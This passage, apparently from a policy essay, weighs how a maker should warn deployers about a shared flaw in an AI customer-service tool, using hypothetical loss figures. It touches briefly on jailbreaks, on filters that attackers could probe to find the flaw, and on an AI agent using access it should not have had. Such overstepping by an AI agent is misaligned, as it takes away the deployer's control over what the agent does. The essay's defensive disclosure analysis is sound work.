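A clinic can't tell from the setting whether attackers have already been inside, because it doesn't know what to look for in its records. Recipients may also put off a change that comes without a reason. And the 0.1% could be too low, because an attacker with an AI model may be able to work out the flaw from the setting, as LiteLLM feared attackers would do from its patch.

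A maker can do both in stages, by sending the setting to the whole early group and giving the description to the security teams that agree to search their records. SAFE's proposed detection rules would fall in between, since a deployer can use a rule to detect that an attack has happened without learning every step of it. For some failures, though, the maker has nothing to send. Krell told Muncaster that there may be no patch to issue when an AI agent uses access it shouldn't have had.

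### Fixing the flaw at the source

The maker may not need deployers to act if the tool runs on the maker's own servers or the developer of the underlying model can block the attack, because one change then protects everyone. A filter that stopped 90% of attacks would cut the expected loss in the example from $6.8 million to about $0.7 million without anyone being warned. It would also protect the small shops, which no version of the early warning does.

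However, attackers may notice the filter and use it to find the flaw. If they were certain to find it this way, the attacks that still got through would cost $6.8 million, the same as doing nothing. A faulty filter could also make the tool refuse harmless questions at all 1,240 deployers on the same day. A fix at the source can't reach an open-weight model or an old version that a deployer runs on its own machines.

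The Frontier Model Forum's agreement works mainly at the developer level, since its members can change the models that deployers use. That is a good reason to warn developers about a jailbreak first. Deployers still need to hear about it afterwards, because a new filter doesn't recover records that attackers have already copied.

### Whether recipients must act

The figures for the hosting companies assume that all five act on the warning. If only three do, the expected loss is $5.6 million instead of $3.7 million. If only one does, the expected loss is $7.4 million, more than if the maker had warned nobody, because all five could still leak the warning.

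A duty to act would reduce this harm and also stop a deployer from ignoring a warning to avoid inconveniencing its customers. Governments already impose such duties on themselves. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes a CISA directive on how federal civilian agencies should decide which flaws to fix first. The directive generally doesn't apply to private companies.

If the only remedy is to switch to a fallback, a duty to act on warnings would make every recipient switch at once, whether or not its own risk justifies it. The duty would also make false alarms more harmful, and it may discourage companies from signing up. A milder rule would require recipients to confirm within a day that they have applied the protection, have found another way to stop the attack, or are not affected. The maker would then know whom to call, and could exclude organisations that never reply from the next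 group warned early.

### Whether to hide who is protected

Hiding the list of recipients makes it harder for attackers to move to unprotected deployers and for developers to seek out unwarned auditors. Unlike hidden car trackers, a hidden list does little to discourage attackers who lose nothing when an attempt fails.

Secrecy can also falsely reassure deployers who were not warned. To limit this, the maker can publish its rule for choosing recipients but not their names, and tell verified customers whether they are on the list if they ask.

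### A schedule for one shared flaw

For the flaw in the customer-service tool, the maker would first check whether it or the model's developer can block the attack centrally with a filter, and would test that filter on ordinary questions before turning it on. It would send the protective setting to the five hosting companies the same day and ask each to confirm within 24 hours. If most of them failed to reply, following up with them would be better than moving on to the next group.

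The other clinics would get the warning next, then the retailers, and all of them would receive only the setting. With the figures above, this brings the expected loss to $1.8 million, or about $0.2 million if the filter also works and doesn't reveal the flaw. Clinics that couldn't apply the setting would have to turn the tool off and answer questions by phone. Those that share a call centre would need to agree on who gets its spare capacity before the warning goes out to all of them.

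The small shops are harder to warn safely. Each has little to lose, and if the warning described the flaw and each recipient had a 0.5% chance of leaking it, adding a thousand recipients would bring the chance of a leak to over 99%. Even if the warning gave only the setting, the chance would be about 63%. The maker would do best to reach all the shops at once, through an automatic update if the tool has one, and publish the fix the same day, along with how to check for past attacks and which versions it had tested and found safe.

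### What to measure

An operator of a warning scheme needs figures on everyone the warning could affect, not just the recipients:

- how long each group of deployers takes to receive the warning and then to protect itself;
- the share of expected losses that the warning covers, as well as the share of deployers (the five hosting companies account for 55% of the possible losses in the example);
- attacks and losses among warned deployers and, separately, among unwarned ones, each compared with their own past;
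- the total number of attempted attacks, to tell whether attackers gave up or moved;
- waits and errors at each fallback, including for customers who were already using it;
- attacks that use the flaw before publication, and whether they start soon after a new group hears of it;
- false alarms, and what the precautions cost;
- unwarned deployers that drop their usual checks, and users who leave a warned deployer for a riskier one.

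Even with these figures, it's hard to know what would have happened without the warning. Economists have dealt with the same problem in job-search programmes, where helping one person find work may take a job from another. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly varied the share of eligible young jobseekers offered help, from none to all, across 235 areas of France. Those offered help were more likely to find stable work, but partly at the expense of those who weren't.

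An operator could do something similar by grouping deployers that share a fallback and warning a different fraction of each group first. Deliberately delaying a warning about a dangerous flaw would be hard to defend. Delays would be easier to justify for minor flaws and drills, or when the operator can't contact everyone at once and has to choose an order among equally urgent deployers anyway. Attackers may still move between groups, so the operator would also have to track total attacks across all of them.

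Unwarned deployers have no obvious reason to send the operator their figures, and asking them about a particular flaw could reveal it. The operator would need to agree on routine reporting with them before any incident, or get totals from model providers and insurers that already see losses among both warned and unwarned deployers.
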